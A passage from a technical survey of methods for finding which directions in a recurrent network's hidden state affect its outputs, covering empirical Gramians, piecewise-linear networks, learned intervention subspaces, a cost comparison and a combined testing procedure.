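where $S$ is the stacked matrix of output derivatives from the trajectory analysis. $W_x$ measures how much the state varies in ordinary use. $W_g$ is the trajectory observability Gramian pooled over states and inputs. Balanced truncation then works as in a linear system, with these matrices in place of the two Gramians.

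Otto and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require small deviations. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the method keeps. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of the outputs from $Ph$ has a mean squared error of at most

$$\operatorname{tr}\left[W_g\,(I-P)\,W_x\,(I-P)^\top\right].$$

Averaging gradients over the input distribution can prevent us from dismissing a unit just because its slope is small at the mean input. For example, suppose a tanh unit's total input is Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The unit's output has a variance of 0.064, but the derivative at the mean predicts only 0.000007. Averaging the squared slope over the distribution gives a loose upper bound of 0.16, because the input sometimes comes close to zero, where the slope is large.

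The natural spread of the states takes the place of a chosen perturbation size. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the input would almost never get near zero, so the average would not reflect the effect of a push of −4.

The method also fails when a network stores a bit in two separate clusters of states. For the tanh unit that stores a bit by feeding its output back to itself with a weight of 4, the value one step later has a variance of about 1 across the two memories, but the formula gives 0.00003. The bound doesn't apply because a distribution with two separate clusters is not Gaussian. Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for many other distributions, but networks with discrete memories are a hard case.

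The number of samples needed depends on how many directions matter appreciably, not on the size of the state. Otto and colleagues demonstrate the method on a three-dimensional system and a simulated fluid jet with 100,000 state variables, but not on GRUs or LSTMs. They also give a version that finds curved coordinates instead of directions. This version may make better reduced models, but it doesn't give an experimenter a single vector to add to the state. Only $W_g$ matters for predicting the effects of edits, as in the linear theory.

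### Piecewise-linear networks

Another option is to use a network whose nonlinearity is simple enough to analyse exactly. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks with the update

$$h(t+1) = A\,h(t) + W\max(h(t),0) + U x(t) + b,$$

where $A$ is diagonal. The signs of the hidden units divide the state space into regions, up to $2^n$ for $n$ units. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every positive unit and a 0 for every other. Within one region, the recurrent Jacobian is constant and equal to $A + WD$, and with zero input the only candidate for a fixed point is

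$$h^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1}b.$$

If the signs of $h^*$ match $D$, then $h^*$ is a true fixed point, and its location is exact apart from rounding. Otherwise the candidate lies outside the region it was computed for. With 256 units there are about $10^{77}$ regions, too many to check, so Eisenmann and colleagues start from a random $D$, solve for $h^*$, use its signs as the next $D$, and repeat until the signs match. The search also finds cycles and is fast in practice, but it may not find every fixed point.

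These networks also make it possible to calculate how large a push can be before the linear prediction fails. As long as no unit has a different sign in the two runs, the prediction is exact. A push $\varepsilon v$ brings unit $i$ to its boundary $k$ steps later when

$$\varepsilon\,[\Phi(t+k,t)\,v]_i = -h_i(t+k),$$

and the first crossing over all units and steps, as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, is the limit. For example, suppose that $h_1$ receives $\max(h_2,0)$, the output is $h_1$ and $h_2 = 0.3$. Lowering $h_2$ by up to 0.3 changes the next output by exactly the predicted amount. Lowering it by 1 should change the output by −1, but the actual change is −0.3, because the slope is 1 for the first 30% of the path and 0 for the rest.

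Replacing a trained GRU or LSTM with such a piecewise-linear network loses the multiplication of gate and content. The network's input Jacobian is always $U$, so a word has the same immediate effect in every state. "Not" can change the effect of "bad" only at steps after "bad" is read, by moving the state into another linear region. The network can approximate a product of gate and content with many small linear pieces, but this takes extra units. Replacing only the sigmoids and tanhs inside a GRU with piecewise-linear functions doesn't make the GRU piecewise linear, because the update is quadratic wherever a gate that depends linearly on the state multiplies the state.

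A replacement model may also use different directions from the original network, even if it reproduces the network's outputs. Eisen and colleagues' neural ODE predicted trajectories almost perfectly, but its Jacobians were useless. Smith and colleagues' switching linear models stay closer to the original because they use the RNN's own Jacobians, but they also need to be tested with interventions on the original network.

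### Subspaces learned from interventions

One can also learn directions from the outcomes of interventions instead of deriving them from the equations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) takes the part of a state that lies in some subspace and copies it from one run (the source) into another (the base). It adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the altered run produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. Because DAS uses the network's real response to finite changes, it accounts for saturation and gate switching on the input pairs in the training set.

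But the training objective also affects the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz analyse this for transformer language models. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the output at the midpoint between them. To first order, copying the component along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by $(w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. Over any orthonormal basis, these changes sum to $w^\top\Delta$, which gives their result that the effects of copying each component add up to the effect of copying the whole state.

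Their two-dimensional example has $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does copying only the component along $\Delta$. Copying the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes the output by 1.207, because it moves the state partly along the second axis, where the two runs don't differ. Copying the component at right angles to that halfway direction changes the output by −0.207. Copying the component along a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state without isolating the variable any better.

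An objective that always rewards a larger effect will find such a direction. If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change of state, the largest possible effect relative to the whole state is

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

which is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80. On a film-review task, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole final state in six small language models. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of the whole state, with everything else unchanged, removed most of the excess. A learned part that exceeds the whole is therefore not stronger evidence that the network stores the variable there.

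Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test GRUs or LSTMs, but their first-order argument requires only a smooth function from the state to the output. The hidden state of a recurrent network is a convenient case because copying all of it reproduces the source run's later outputs exactly, provided both runs receive the same inputs after the copy. The theorem is limited when the two states are far apart. The midpoint gradient removes the second-order error for the whole state but generally not for a part, so the sum over parts can be wrong.

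Learned interventions can also produce states that the network never reaches on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that even copying single coordinates between natural states can produce such states, for almost any shape of the natural distribution. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the centre. Some published experiments go much further, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

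To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps the altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. A version that penalizes only the directions relevant to the hypothesis improved interventions on unfamiliar cases in synthetic tasks. These experiments did not use GRUs or LSTMs either. In a gated network, staying close to natural states wouldn't make the linear prediction accurate, because gates also switch as the network moves from one natural state to another.

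### Cost and guarantees

The table compares the methods for a GRU with 256 coordinates, one output and a horizon of 10.

| Method | What it gives | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory gradients | The first-order effect of every push from one state | 11 backward passes per state | Exact as the push size approaches zero |
| Gradients averaged at four points along a push | Each coordinate's contribution to the effect of that push | 4 runs and 44 backward passes per push | The contributions add up to the true effect as the number of points grows |
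| Empirical Gramian, four sizes and both signs | The average output energy of finite pushes | 2,048 altered runs per state | Exact if the network is linear |
| State and gradient covariance | Directions that vary naturally and affect the output | One backward pass per gradient sample | A bound on the average error if the states are Gaussian |
| Piecewise-linear replacement | Fixed points and the limits of each linear region | Training a new network, then solving a linear system per guess | Exact for the replacement only |
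| Learned subspace | A subspace whose contents change the output as intended | A run and a backward pass per training example | None beyond the test on held-out pairs |

An empirical Gramian takes a few hundred times as much arithmetic as the trajectory gradients, but 2,048 runs of ten steps are still little work for a GPU. The number of states and inputs to test adds more to the total computation, so it makes sense to use gradients to choose where to perturb the network.

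### A combined procedure

1. Choose the horizon, the largest edit of interest and an acceptable error. On one set of sequences, compute the trajectory gradients and keep the leading directions for each group of inputs.
2. Add directions that the gradients may have missed. These include the axes of saturated units and the recurrent weight vectors of gates that are nearly open or shut, since a push along a gate's weight vector changes its total input the most.
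3. Push along every candidate with both signs and several sizes, and record the gates at each step up to the horizon. Where a gate moves by more than about 0.1, add sizes around the point where it switches, and test pairs of directions together.
4. Fix the directions and sizes, then repeat the pushes on held-out sequences with random directions of equal length as a baseline. If the intervention copies part of a state, copy the whole state as well.
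5. For each direction, sign and horizon, report the range of sizes over which the prediction stayed within the acceptable error, and the share of held-out inputs for which it did.

Even with the second step, the procedure can't find every combination of directions that acts only jointly.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) provides some evidence that measured responses to small pushes can predict the results of larger edits. Erramilli repeatedly edited the internal state of twelve small transformers to bring a target quantity to a chosen value. He used small positive and negative edits to measure how strongly the target responded, then predicted the final errors with a linear formula based on these responses and the starting errors. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors, although at the largest offsets the response differed from a straight line by 16% of the output's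 movement. The study did not include GRUs or LSTMs.

Erramilli also found that, in GPT-2-small, a model that included interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects of unseen ablations more accurately, but using it didn't reliably lead to better choices of ablation. If the purpose of the analysis is to choose an edit, the held-out test should therefore also score the chosen edit.

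The final report could give ranges like these from the toy network. For $h_3$ with $b=+1$ and a horizon of one step, the prediction is within 20% of the true effect for pushes from −0.49 to +0.32. With $b=-1$ the range is −0.32 to +0.49, so the prediction is this accurate for both inputs only between −0.32 and +0.32. The ranking of $h_3$ above $h_2$ by size of effect holds over a wider range, for pushes smaller than about 0.85 with either value of $b$.
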